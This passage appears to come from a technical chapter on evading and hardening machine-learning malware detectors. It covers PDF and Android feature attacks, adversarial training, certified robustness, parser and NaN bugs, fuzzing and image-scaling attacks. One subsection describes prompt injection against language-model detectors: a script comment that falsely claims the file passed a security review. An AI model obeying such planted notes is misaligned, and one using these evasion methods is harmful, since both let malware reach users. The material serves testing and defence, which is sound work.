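One PDF's score from the PDFRate imitation fell from 0.998 to 0.43 when the program inserted pages from a benign document. The increase in font objects, from 0 to 70, had the largest effect. Malware authors had seldom put text in their files, so the model had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware. Even the count of JavaScript keywords was easy to lower, although the malware relied on JavaScript, because Acrobat Reader would run the script without the keyword.

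Xu and colleagues selected the 500 files from an initial 10,980. They lost most of the others because the sandbox did not reproduce their network activity. They then kept only files that both detectors caught, and Hidost had already missed 882 of the 1,384 that reached that stage. The attack also received an exact score for every variant, with no limit on submissions, whereas the mail scanner's attacker has 300 attempts and sees only whether a message arrives.

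### Altering Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up weighted features like the toy detector. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular component, such as a permission or a web address. The researchers copied working pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones, behind a condition that is never true when the app runs, so the copied code could not interfere with the malware. Automatic code analysis can't easily resolve the condition, so scanners couldn't easily detect and remove the copied code as dead code. To estimate side effects, the researchers first inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and rejected any that raised the score overall.

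The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN detected 5,330 malicious apps in the test set, and the attack produced a version that evaded DREBIN for every one of them that its tools could process. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

The attack worked equally well on Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. A single piece of copied code can change many features at once, so the additional changes require little extra work. Counting altered features may therefore make a defence look strong even if it hardly slows down someone altering real apps.

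The 100% success rate should be read with some caution, because the attacker knew everything about the detector and the researchers left out apps on which their code-analysis tool crashed. They relied mainly on the attack's design to preserve each app's behaviour, and tested this only by installing the altered app and starting it in an emulator.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that checking whether a modified app starts has made attacks on Android detectors look more practical than they are. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can start normally after it has lost its malicious function. The researchers judge that few of the apps produced by Pierazzi and colleagues' method work, and attribute this to the amount of code it copies. In one example, adding a single web address also added the entire code class that contained it and a dummy version of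 Android's telephone manager.

Scano and colleagues' own tool makes smaller changes and compares records of what the original and altered apps do when they run, including their calls to the operating system. They report high evasion rates against four detectors with few queries, and about half as many detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. They have an interest in showing that rival tools fail, but Pierazzi and colleagues had already described their own emulator check as basic and unable to explore every path through an app. The newer work therefore lowers confidence in the earlier success rate, but it doesn't suggest that the detectors are safer. It also gives testers a reason to count every file they tried to alter, including those that broke, when they report an attack's success rate.

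### Text aimed at a language model

Some detectors pass an email or script to a language model with instructions to judge whether it is malicious. An attacker can add innocent material to the item, as spammers did with good words. Because the model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's text together, the attacker can also write something that resembles an instruction or a finding, such as a note claiming that the file has already passed a security review. This is a form of prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model treats the note as guidance rather than only as part of the evidence.

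The constraints on real files apply here too, but some are easier to meet. A comment does not affect how a script runs, so the attacker can write almost anything there without breaking the malware. A person who read the comment would probably find it suspicious. A scanner that removed comments first would stop this attack, but not one that hid the same words in a variable name or a string the program uses. Testers should run such files through the complete detector, because the verdict depends on the model, the operator's instructions and how the software extracts the text.

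## Testing and hardening a detector against evasion

To run an evasion test, testers alter malware that a detector already catches, staying within the limits of an attacker profile, and count how many of the altered files evade the detector and still work. Anyone who proposes a defence has to run the same test. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that failed once somebody else attacked them.

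### The test, step by step

The tester first fixes the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything would look perfectly robust. For the mail service, this means finding the threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign attachments and keeping it there for the whole test. Setting the threshold accurately requires many benign files. Ten false positives in a sample of 10,000 give a measured rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 false positives in 100,000 files, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

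The files should come from the setting where the detector works. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, Kaya (2023) took a standard approach and trained a malware detector on records of how programs behave in sandboxes. The detector performed poorly on behaviour recorded in realistic, uncontrolled environments, even though nobody had altered the malware to fool it.

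The tester next takes the budget of changes and submissions from the attacker profile. The budget should use units that reflect the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues counted altered bytes in their work on Gmail, but they admit this is a rough measure, since an attacker can rewrite a whole comment in a web page as easily as one letter of it. For the toy detector, "ten added strings, unpacking allowed" is more informative than "eleven changes".

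The tester then chooses the attacks. At least one should be designed around the detector's defences, and another should pick permitted changes at random, as a baseline. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, show why the baseline is useful. Their attack program learns which pieces of benign code to add to a malicious Android app and when to submit it. It is trained on a substitute model, which the attacker builds to imitate a detector they can't inspect. With 20 submissions and no information except the verdicts, it got 78.8% of the malware past its targets, averaged over 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. Random choice achieved 59.4%, which beat one published attack (56.6%) and came close to another (61.5%). Both published attacks were designed to use the target's scores, which weren't available in this test. Even so, a tester who relied on either would have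 badly underestimated a capable attacker.

The tester then has to check that every altered file still works. Park (2020) notes in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that many published attacks never produce a program, only a list of feature values. Broken files can distort a result in either direction. Suppose a tester alters 20 ransomware programs and breaks 8 of them, and the detector lets through 6 of the 12 working files and 5 of the broken ones. Counting all 11 gives the attack a success rate of 55%, although only 6 of the 20 attempts (30%) delivered working ransomware. But it would be wrong to count the 8 broken files as successes for the detector, because a more careful attacker might not have broken them. Among the working files, the attack's success rate was 50%. The tester should report all of these counts.

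Finally, the tester repeats the test with several budgets and plots the success rate against the budget, because detectors that perform equally well at one budget may differ widely at another. Two detectors may each let through 10% of the malware when the attacker adds ten strings, but at twenty strings one may let through 15% and the other 95%. The curve can also show whether the test's attack is strong enough. If the profile lets the attacker change everything the model uses, the success rate should approach 100% as the budget grows. If it instead levels off well below that, the attack is probably too weak.

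### When a defence only hides the gradient

A weak attack can make a useless defence look strong. For example, the toy detector could round the number of ordinary strings down to the nearest ten before it calculates the score, while the attacker can only add strings. One extra string would then change nothing, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it would make no progress. The tester would report a success rate of 0%. But twenty added strings would still lower the packed ransomware's score to 0.0, as before, and an attacker who adds ten at a time would get there in two steps.

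This is called gradient obfuscation. Eykholt and colleagues explain that a defence can cause it by making the model's function discontinuous, adding randomness, or making the gradient vanish or explode. Anish Athalye and colleagues found that most evasion defences proposed until then depended on it, and that attackers could easily get around it. Researchers have since expected defences to withstand adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and plans for it.

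The people who invent a defence are not always the best at attacking it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes how researchers in 2020 defeated 13 defences that had been presented at leading conferences and already tested against repeated attacks. Kaya also defeated a range of published tools for detecting altered inputs, by making those inputs statistically similar to normal ones.

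Eykholt and colleagues object to testing models in isolation and think this standard is now too strict for defences. Their objection is fair for a whole mail service, but it doesn't make hiding a model's gradient a safer defence.

### Gmail's file-type model before and after the fix

Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail route files to scanners by type, is the best-documented case of a production detector being tested and hardened against evasion. A misrouted file never reaches the scanner trained to catch it. According to Google, Magika sent 11% more files to specialised AI document scanners than the earlier rule-based systems did.

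Magika reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file, or 1,536 in total. Nasr and colleagues tested it on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types it recognised. When the files didn't have to open afterwards, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. The researchers then tried seven common formats, changing only bytes that can be altered without harming the file, such as those in comments. Changing thirteen bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of these files, and changing more made it misidentify all of them.

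The 90% figure is the rate of misidentification, not how often malware reached an inbox. The test of the full pipeline showed only that delivery was possible, and it started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products already missed.

After the public release exposed the parameters of Gmail's model, retraining it and keeping the new version private gave limited protection. An attacker using one substitute model succeeded only 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, but training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them raised the success rate again. Secretly shifting which parts of the file the model reads failed in the same way against an attacker with enough computing power.

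The defence Google deployed scrambles the 1,536 bytes before they reach the model. It uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. The scrambling spreads a change in one byte to others nearby, so an attacker without the key can't predict what the model will receive. More rounds would hide more but leave too little pattern for the model to learn from. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

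| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model; files may break | 5 | 90% |
| The deployed model; files must keep their format | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute for a privately retrained model | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes for the scrambled model, but not its key | 50 | 20% |

The fall from 90% to 20% is less dramatic than it looks because the first two attackers have the deployed model's parameters and the last doesn't. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who has full access, or who can make enough queries, could still succeed. Their test was fair in one important respect, since it let the attacker know the scrambling method and train substitutes with other keys. The protection depends on the key staying secret, which is realistic on Google's servers but much harder for a product installed on customers' computers. They confirmed that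 the malware still worked for the files in their demonstration, but didn't check this across all the formats.

### Whether AI makes variants cheaper

Language models can rewrite malware or produce new versions of it, which could change the budget in an attacker profile. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that variants now take few resources to produce, but they differ on how much this helps attackers evade detection.

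In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had a commercial model write many versions of a program that steals data. Each version that passed their tests cost between $0.41 and $0.73. The versions differed enough to confuse some machine-learning tools that group related malware, but a single signature matched all of them. But the researchers assumed that the defender had samples to study, and they tested only static detection, which examines a file without running it.

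Rewriting existing malware had a modest effect in *LLMalMorph* (2025). The most successful type of rewriting lowered the detection rate for Babuk, a ransomware program, from about 84% to 74%. Programs that AI wrote from scratch evaded detection more often. In *MalGEN* (2025), 43% to 48% of the samples, depending on the model, evaded all of VirusTotal's more than 75 antivirus engines. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because new malware written by a person would also match no existing signature.

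*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested security products on real Windows systems. The products stopped unmodified malware in 15 of 18 cases, but AI agents got malware to run without being stopped in 71 of 90 runs. An attack counted as successful even if it set off an alert, so a company with analysts watching for alerts would do better than these results. The products also combine several kinds of defence, so the result can't be attributed to weaknesses in their learned models.

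None of the four compares the resources needed for an AI-generated evasion with those a person would need to achieve the same success rate. For now, an operator has good reason to allow the attacker many more variants than before, but less reason to assume that each variant is better at evading a model. A single signature caught every version, which also fits the argument by Konstantin Berlin at Sophos that the hard part is producing attacks with no identifying feature in common.

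### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. In its full form, it solves a problem with two competing parts:

minimise over the model's weights: the average of max loss(model(x′), y)

Here y is the correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model's verdict is. The maximum represents the attacker's search, among all permitted alterations x′ of a training file, for the one with the highest loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

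Training the toy detector on packed ransomware with 20 added strings might change the weight of each ordinary string from −0.1 to −0.05. The attacker would then need 40 strings instead of 20, or ten instead of five after unpacking the code. But the change would also raise the scores of harmless programs that contain ordinary strings. A small encryption tool that is not packed and contains eight of them scored −0.3 before and passed. It would now score 2.0 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.1, and the detector would flag it.

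Adversarial training, which retrains a detector on altered samples, has held up better than other defences, though early results were uneven. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) found that retraining on some altered samples made networks more resistant, but adding more raised the misclassification rate again, to as much as 79%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that training on correctly labelled altered samples consistently reduced evasion, though many of its samples could evade only the weaker detectors.

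McFadden and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They put seven Android detectors through 15 rounds of attack and retraining, then attacked them again with full access to the hardened models. They used their own attack and the one that Pierazzi and colleagues built in 2019:

| Training used samples from | Success of the 2026 attack | Success of the 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
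| The 2019 attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The results for one detector, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), were more extreme than the averages. After training on the 2019 attack, it let through only 7.8% of that attack's samples, but the 2026 attack succeeded against it 77.4% of the time. A team that tested the detector only with the attack used in training would have thought it nearly safe.

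Detectors are even more vulnerable to kinds of change that were absent from their training. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on half of the available code pieces, their attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using those pieces and 91.3% using the full set. Nasr and colleagues saw the same pattern in Magika. Training against changes of up to a given number of bytes gave some protection, but almost every attack that changed more bytes succeeded. Adversarial training therefore mainly protects against the changes its designers anticipated. McFadden and colleagues also assume that adding benign code never breaks an app, which Scano and colleagues dispute. Their success rates may therefore be too high, though this would not explain the large differences between them.

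Ordinary updates can undo the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors every month with 400 new samples, the success rate of a fixed white-box attack over three years rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including altered samples in each update kept the rate at 0.6%. An attacker who adapted to the updates might do better than this fixed attack.

### Monotonic models and removed features

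In a monotonic model, increasing a feature can raise the score or leave it alone but can never lower it. The model learns only signs of malice and gives no credit for looking harmless. For the toy detector, this means forbidding negative weights. The best permitted weight for ordinary strings is then 0:

score = 2.0 × E + 1.5 × P − 1.5

Packed ransomware scores 2.0 no matter how many strings the attacker adds. Hoffman describes a commercial antivirus product that researchers defeated by attaching strings its model associated with benign files. A monotonic model would have blocked that attack.

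The change makes the detector less accurate. The word processor that can encrypt documents used to score −3.5 because of its 40 ordinary strings, but it now scores 0.5 and the detector flags it. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would let the word processor pass, but it would also let unpacked ransomware pass, because that scores 0.5 too. The attacker would then only need to unpack the code, whereas evading the original detector also required adding five strings.

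The guarantee also covers only changes that increase features. Unpacking a file lowers P, so it still works as an evasion. Designers have to watch for features that fall when an attacker adds material, such as the average randomness of a file's bytes, which drops when someone appends plain text. Hoffman says that monotonic models are less accurate overall but gives no figures. In 2021, Microsoft's antivirus service was using three monotonic models alongside other kinds of defence.

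A stronger measure is to remove features that attackers can easily alter. If the toy detector ignores strings and packing, changing them doesn't help the attacker, because only the encryption calls count. The detector then catches all ransomware that makes those calls, but it also flags every backup tool and word processor that can encrypt a file. The approach works best when malware needs some feature that benign files seldom have, as with the model built around the features that malicious PDFs need. But designers can misjudge what malware needs, as Xu and colleagues found with the JavaScript keywords in PDFs.

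### Certified robustness

An evasion test can only show that the attacks tried in it failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated set can change the verdict on a particular file. The proof is simple for a detector that uses a weighted sum. On the original toy detector, each added string lowers the packed ransomware's score of 2.0 by 0.1, so no attacker can get it through by adding 19 strings or fewer. After unpacking, the guarantee covers only up to four added strings.

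A neural network has no such simple formula, but designers can build a detector that makes the proof possible. For example, a detector could divide each file into nine pieces, judge each piece separately and follow the majority. If it judges seven pieces malicious, an attacker who can alter only two of them can't change the verdict, whatever they write there, because five malicious votes remain. But each judgement uses only a ninth of the file, so the detector may miss malware that is recognisable only as a whole.

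The proof covers only the changes it lists. If the attacker appends ten harmless pieces instead of altering two, the vote becomes twelve to seven in favour of "benign". Certification gives more certainty than adversarial training does, but usually about a narrower range of attacks. Hoffman adds that a certificate is of limited use if it lapses whenever the model is trained on new data, because malware detectors have to be retrained often.

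### What robustness costs

All of these defences can make a detector flag more benign files. If hardening raised the mail service's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, its false alerts would rise from 999 to 4,995 a day. With the same number of true alerts, precision would fall from 49.8% to 16.5%, and reviewing every alert would take about 62 eight-hour shifts a day instead of 21.

A comparison by the security company McAfee shows how easily a defence can look good if nobody fixes the false-positive rate first. Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, tried four defences on a detector that counts 491 kinds of system call. The last column below applies their error rates to the mail service:

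| Defence | Altered malware caught | Ordinary malware caught | Benign files passed | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 88.3% | 96.4% | 35,964 |
| Adversarial training | 93.1% | 88.8% | 99.5% | 4,995 |
| Compressing the features to 19 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 325,674 |

The two defences performed almost equally well on altered malware, but the compressed model wrongly flagged nearly a third of benign files, so it would be useless for mail. The other two methods, defensive distillation (training a second model on the first one's probabilities) and feature squeezing (simplifying the inputs), each wrongly flagged more than 40% of benign files and caught less than 60% of the altered malware.

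Scores improved in every column here after adversarial training, which seems to contradict the idea of a trade-off. But Huang and colleagues at McAfee also removed duplicates and rebalanced the training data, so the altered samples may not account for all of the improvement. The altered test files also came from the same kind of attack as the altered files used in training, which is the easiest case for this defence.

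Training Magika against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Even the drop to 97% triples the number of errors. If those rates held for a million attachments a day, misidentified files would rise from 10,000 to 30,000. Nasr and colleagues rejected the method partly because of this loss of accuracy.

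In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. F1 combines precision with the share of malware caught, so we can't tell from F1 alone how much of the drop came from false alerts. The effect varied widely, with one detector falling from 78.7 to 60.8 and another rising slightly from 79.4 to 80.1. Over three years, the hardened detectors did a little better on average than the originals, whose performance had become very poor.

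Hoffman argues that the trade-off arises because the patterns attackers exploit often help tell ordinary files apart. This is true of strings in the toy detector, but how much accuracy a real detector loses depends on whether it has other evidence to use. An operator can measure the loss only by setting the original and hardened models to the same false-positive rate and comparing how much ordinary and altered malware each catches.

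Running both models and flagging whatever either one flags would keep the original's ability to catch ordinary malware, but it would also combine their false positives. If each model wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files and they never wrongly flag the same file, the mail service gets 1,998 false alerts a day, and both thresholds have to be raised to get back to 999.

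## How bugs in the surrounding code change a verdict

Hardening a model improves the rule it learned, but the detector still depends on the software that computes the features and the score. Even a well-trained model can label malware as safe if the parser misreads the file or the code makes an arithmetic error.

### A score that is not a number

Suppose the toy detector's developers notice that large programs contain more ordinary strings than small ones, whatever the programs do. They replace the count with a percentage:

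S = 100 × ordinary strings / all readable strings

A packed ransomware program may contain no readable strings at all, and S then becomes 0 / 0, which has no answer. Plain Python would stop with an error. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, instead returns a special value called "not a number", or NaN, and at most prints a warning. Adding NaN to anything, or multiplying anything by it, gives NaN again:

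score = 2.0 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 − 0.1 × NaN − 1.5 = NaN

The detector flags a file if its score is above 0. Checking whether NaN is above or below any number returns false, so the detector passes the ransomware without raising an error. The ransomware would have scored 2.0 if S had been 0.

Retraining can't fix this. Even a monotonic version of the model, which gives ordinary strings a weight of 0, would fail the same way, because 0 × NaN is still NaN. The attacker also doesn't need to know the weights or the threshold.

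The developers could reverse the test, so that the detector passes a file only if its score is 0 or below. NaN fails that test too, so the detector would flag the ransomware, along with every harmless file that has no readable strings. A better repair is to define S as 0 for such files. The software should also check every score for NaN before comparing it with the threshold, and send any file that produces one to another scanner or an analyst. A tester can look for this kind of bug by submitting files for which one of the detector's counts or measurements is zero.

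### What can go wrong in each component

Stevens and colleagues list the components of a typical machine-learning program and the faults an attacker might exploit in each:

| Component | Typical faults | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Too few checks on the input | Wrong label, wrong cluster, crash, code execution |
| Prediction | Numbers too large or too small to store, NaN, lost precision | Wrong label |
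| Training calculations | The same numerical faults | Badly trained model, or training that never finishes |
| Stored model | Lost precision | Wrong label |
| Clustering | The same numerical faults | Wrong cluster |

Malware analysts use clustering, which groups similar items without labels, to sort new samples into families, so an attacker who gets a sample into the wrong cluster may delay its analysis. Code execution is the most serious outcome, because an attacker who can run commands on the scanner's computer can choose any verdict. Stevens and colleagues point out that an attacker may still prefer a less powerful exploit if it is harder to notice.

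Crashes are easier to notice than wrong labels, but they can have the same effect. If a mail service delivers attachments whenever its scanner fails to return a verdict, a file that crashes the scanner reaches the recipient.

Feature extraction matters most to an outside attacker because it must handle whatever file the attacker sends before any other component does. Numerical faults in later components are harder to trigger, because the attacker has to find a file whose features lead to the bad calculation.

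### Turning a wrong verdict into a crash

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to find faults. American Fuzzy Lop, the fuzzer that Stevens and colleagues used, keeps altered inputs that make the program run new parts of its code and alters them further. It reports inputs that crash the program, so it does not report an input that makes a detector give a wrong verdict and exit normally.

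Stevens and colleagues got round this with a method they call steered fuzzing. They first tried it on face detection in OpenCV, an open-source library for processing images:

1. They started with a photograph in which the program correctly found a face.
2. They changed a test copy of the program so that it exited normally if the image-reading code crashed. The fuzzer then ignored those crashes.
3. They added an instruction after the face detector that crashed the program on purpose if it found no face.
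4. They ran the fuzzer, which now reported every altered image in which the program missed the face.

A tester could do the same with a malware detector by starting from a file it flags and programming the detector to crash whenever it classifies an altered version as harmless. The tester would then have to check that each file that triggered the crash is still malicious.

The fuzzer may report a file because the code has a bug or because the model misclassified it. For example, if the fuzzer added 20 ordinary strings to the toy detector's ransomware, the detector would pass the file and trigger the deliberate crash even if the code had no bug. Comparing the computed features with the file's actual contents shows which cause applies. If the features are correct, the model misclassified the file, but if E is 0 for a program that still calls encryption functions, the parser has a bug.

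### Seven bugs

Stevens and colleagues found faults in OpenCV, in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, and in Malheur, an open-source tool that clusters reports of how malware behaved in a sandbox. They also found faults in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files.

| Software | Fault | Result | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption | Code execution | Yes |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption | Crash | Yes |
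| OpenCV | Draws only part of some valid JPEG images | Missed face | No |
| libarchive | Memory corruption from a malformed archive | Code execution | Yes |
| Malheur | Missing check on where it writes in memory | Wrong clusters | No |
| Malheur | Lost precision | No successful attack | No |
| scikit-learn | Lost precision | Wrong predictions | No |

The fuzzer needed 10.1 million alterations to produce the image in which the detector missed the face. Google Photos displayed the image normally, but OpenCV rendered only part of it, so the face detector never received a complete face. The method produced such images in all five trials. An attacker can do all of this work on their own computer and then submit a single image, whereas the evolutionary attack on PDF detectors needed a score from the detector for every variant.

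Malheur keeps the features of all its samples together in memory, and its missing check let a malformed archive overwrite the features of other people's files. If the toy detector processed attachments in batches and had a similar bug, one malformed attachment could change E from 1 to 0 for somebody else's file. A crafted input can't do that if the detector is running correctly. Stevens and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Malheur with address randomisation turned off. A real attacker would first need a way round this standard protection, which moves a program's data to unpredictable places in memory.

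Software loses precision when it stores a number in a format with too few digits. The usual 64-bit format for decimals, for example, can't distinguish 9,007,199,254,740,993 from the whole number just below it. In scikit-learn, very large values of mixed types passed the library's checks and then lost digits, which drastically changed the coefficients of a regression model. Stevens and colleagues found this by reading the code, because their fuzzer didn't work with Python. They also looked in Malheur for a rounding difference large enough to move a sample to another cluster, but didn't find one.

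All three CVEs were for bugs that allowed a crash or code execution, so an operator who tracks only CVEs would not hear of the bugs that could only produce wrong answers. Maintainers marked many of those as not to be fixed.

### A filter for images that crash the program

The project also produced 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. Stevens and colleagues suggest filtering these out by first trying to open each image with a second program, the Python Imaging Library, and rejecting any that fail to open. Only seven (0.22%) got past this check. (*Summoning Demons* misprints the figure as 0.0022%, since 7 / 3,197 is about 0.0022 as a fraction.) Flickr's own image software let six through.

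The check doesn't stop the images with the missed face, because they are valid JPEG files that the second program opens without an error. To catch them, the operator would have to compare how the two programs rendered them.

A mail service could filter other file types the same way, but it would first need to measure how many harmless files the second program rejects. At a million attachments a day, rejecting 0.1% of harmless files would add about as many false alerts as the detector already produces. The second program can also have exploitable bugs, so it should run isolated from the rest of the scanner.

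### Faults in the libraries underneath

Developers of neural networks rarely write the code that reads images or multiplies matrices. They use a framework, which relies on other people's libraries. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the size and dependencies of three frameworks popular at the time. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and used 97 other Python modules. Caffe had only about 127,000 lines but depended on 137 libraries.

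Researchers found dozens of faults, 15 of which received CVEs. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks used, 11 of them in OpenCV, so someone who reviewed only the model and the framework's own code would have missed them.

Xiao and colleagues describe three threats from malformed inputs. The most common is denial of service, in which the program crashes, hangs or runs out of memory. In one case, a crafted sound file put NumPy into an infinite loop, which froze sample applications built on TensorFlow.

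The second threat is evasion. A bug that lets an attacker write to the program's memory could let them overwrite the verdict after the model has calculated it, or make the program skip the model. Xiao and colleagues infer this possibility from the bugs they found, but don't report changing a label this way.

The researchers did demonstrate the third threat, system compromise. A BMP image includes the number of colours it uses, and OpenCV used that number without checking it when copying the colour table into a fixed amount of memory. They sent a crafted image to a sample classifier that came with Caffe and obtained a remote shell, which let them type commands on the computer running the classifier. An attacker with that much control could also change labels, which makes the evasion threat more credible.

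The two research teams disagree about the earlier OpenCV bugs. Xiao and colleagues write that the other team had not found or released any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers confirmed. Stevens and colleagues write that the developers had acknowledged three by January 2016 and promised to address them in later releases. Both accounts could be partly right, since a developer can acknowledge a report without confirming every fault in it. The dispute matters little for a defender, because the developers did confirm the bugs that Xiao and colleagues found, which show the same kind of weakness in the same library.

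### Finding faults in the arithmetic

Xiao and colleagues found most of their bugs by fuzzing, but they warn that fuzzers guided by code coverage work poorly on neural networks. Such a fuzzer marks an altered input as promising when it makes the program run new code. A neural network puts nearly every image through the same layers and instructions, and only the numbers differ, so the fuzzer cannot detect that one image has brought a divisor closer to zero than another.

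Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, search for inputs that trigger numerical bugs. They collected 61 functions that can fail on certain values, and for 25 of them trained a small model to predict whether the function's inputs should go up or down to cause a failure. When a program under test reaches one of these 25 functions, the tool uses this prediction and gradients to work out how to change the program's original input, much as an attacker does to lower a detector's score.

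The researchers tried the tool on 15 programs from GitHub and found 13 numerical bugs. They compared it with five existing tools, including Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, and each of those found three. Developers had confirmed only one of the 13 bugs when the work appeared, so the count depends largely on the researchers' own judgement.

Some of the faults produced no NaN, so a check for NaN would not catch them. When PyTorch computes the cosine similarity of two vectors, it treats any vector with a length below 0.00000001 as if it had exactly that length. In one example, this gave a similarity of 0.84 instead of 0.91. To detect this error, Sharmin and colleagues compared the result with a more stable calculation in NumPy.

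Their most striking case is a model that detects tumours in brain scans. It gave several scans that showed a tumour a score of about 0.499, just low enough for "no tumor". Most of the signals inside the network had dropped to zero, leaving almost no evidence, and the function that produces the final score returns 0.5 when its input is 0. Like the toy detector with NaN, the program passed items when evidence was missing.

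Sharmin and colleagues call this a numerical bug, but it is a doubtful example of an implementation bug. The cause was the method for choosing the network's weights before training. After the researchers changed that method, the model scored the same scans between 0.75 and 0.97. The repair required new weights, so patching the deployed program alone would not have corrected the verdict.

Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested the libraries directly in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*. Their tool uses a language model to read each function's documentation and work out which inputs the function should accept. It then generates such inputs, including extreme values, and reports crashes and any NaN or infinity that the documentation doesn't justify. They ran it on 7,718 functions in 12 libraries and reported 74 issues, of which developers have confirmed 43.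 The check for NaN and infinity found 63 of the 74, but in OpenCV eight of the nine issues were crashes.

Checking one library against another can miss a fault that both share. A mathematical function in SciPy returned infinity for an input of 713, although the correct answer, about 6.7 × 10³⁰⁷, fits in the number format. Duan and colleagues found the same fault in the equivalent functions of six other libraries, so any two of the seven would have agreed on the wrong answer.

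Neither tool shows that an attacker could exploit these faults in a detector. A function may mishandle infinity even if no file can make the detector pass infinity to it. Operators can use the results to decide which calculations to guard, then test whether a real file can trigger the faults.

Duan and colleagues also left out functions that need external files, so their tool doesn't test file parsing, which contained most of the serious bugs in the 2017 studies. A coverage-guided fuzzer still works well on a parser, because different files cause the parser to run different code. To find silent faults as well as crashes, the tester can give each altered file to two independent parsers and compare the features. If one parser reports E = 1 and the other reports E = 0, the file deserves investigation, even if both parsers exit normally.

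### Whether bugs give attackers more power

Stevens and colleagues claim that exploiting bugs enables "strictly more powerful" attacks than crafted inputs do. Taken literally, this means a bug lets an attacker do everything a crafted input could, and more.

Their experiments support the second half, because the corrupted archive changed the features of files the attacker had not sent, and an attacker who can execute code controls every later verdict.

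The first half is weaker, because these attacks need a suitable bug, and even with the source code Stevens and colleagues failed to exploit one of the seven faults. In slides for a talk on the work, they list measuring the attacker's gain and comparing it with other techniques as future work.

Bugs are also easier to remove once somebody has found them. Updates to libarchive and Malheur made them reject the corrupted archives, so the clustering attack immediately stopped working. No comparable update stops an attacker from adding ordinary strings, since any change to the model's weights also affects the verdicts on harmless files. A bug may therefore be more useful to an attacker who needs to deliver malware only once, while an attacker who plans to send malware for years may do better with a weakness in the model.

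The bug would probably be worth trying first for the mail scanner's attacker, who has the parser's source code but doesn't know which version the scanner runs. Fuzzing the parser on their own machine uses none of the 300 test messages, and a single submission would show whether the scanner's version still has the bug.

### Images that change when they shrink

Some attacks exploit the software around the model even though that software works as intended. The best-studied example is image scaling. Many image classifiers accept only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the software shrinks each picture first. A phishing detector that looks for logos in screenshots of web pages may shrink every screenshot this way.

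*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of the attack, gives three requirements for it. The full-size picture must look meaningful to a person, it must become a picture the attacker chose when the software shrinks it, and the two pictures must have different meanings.

When software shrinks a row of eight pixels to two, the simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each group of four and ignores the rest. If all eight pixels start with a brightness of 200 and an attacker sets the two copied pixels to 0, the shrunken row is completely black, although the other six pixels are unchanged. Area scaling averages each group instead, so each pixel in the shrunken row would have a brightness of (3 × 200 + 0) / 4 = 150, which is a little darker than before but far from black.

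Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, gives an upper limit on the share of pixels that affect the result:

r ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

Here β is how many times smaller the picture becomes, σ is the width in pixels of the window that the method uses for each new pixel, and h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The smaller r is, the fewer pixels the attacker has to change and the harder the attack is to see. For the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring examined, the formula gives these limits:

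| Method | Window width | Picture shrunk 4 times | Picture shrunk 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Area | Same as β | 100% | 100% |

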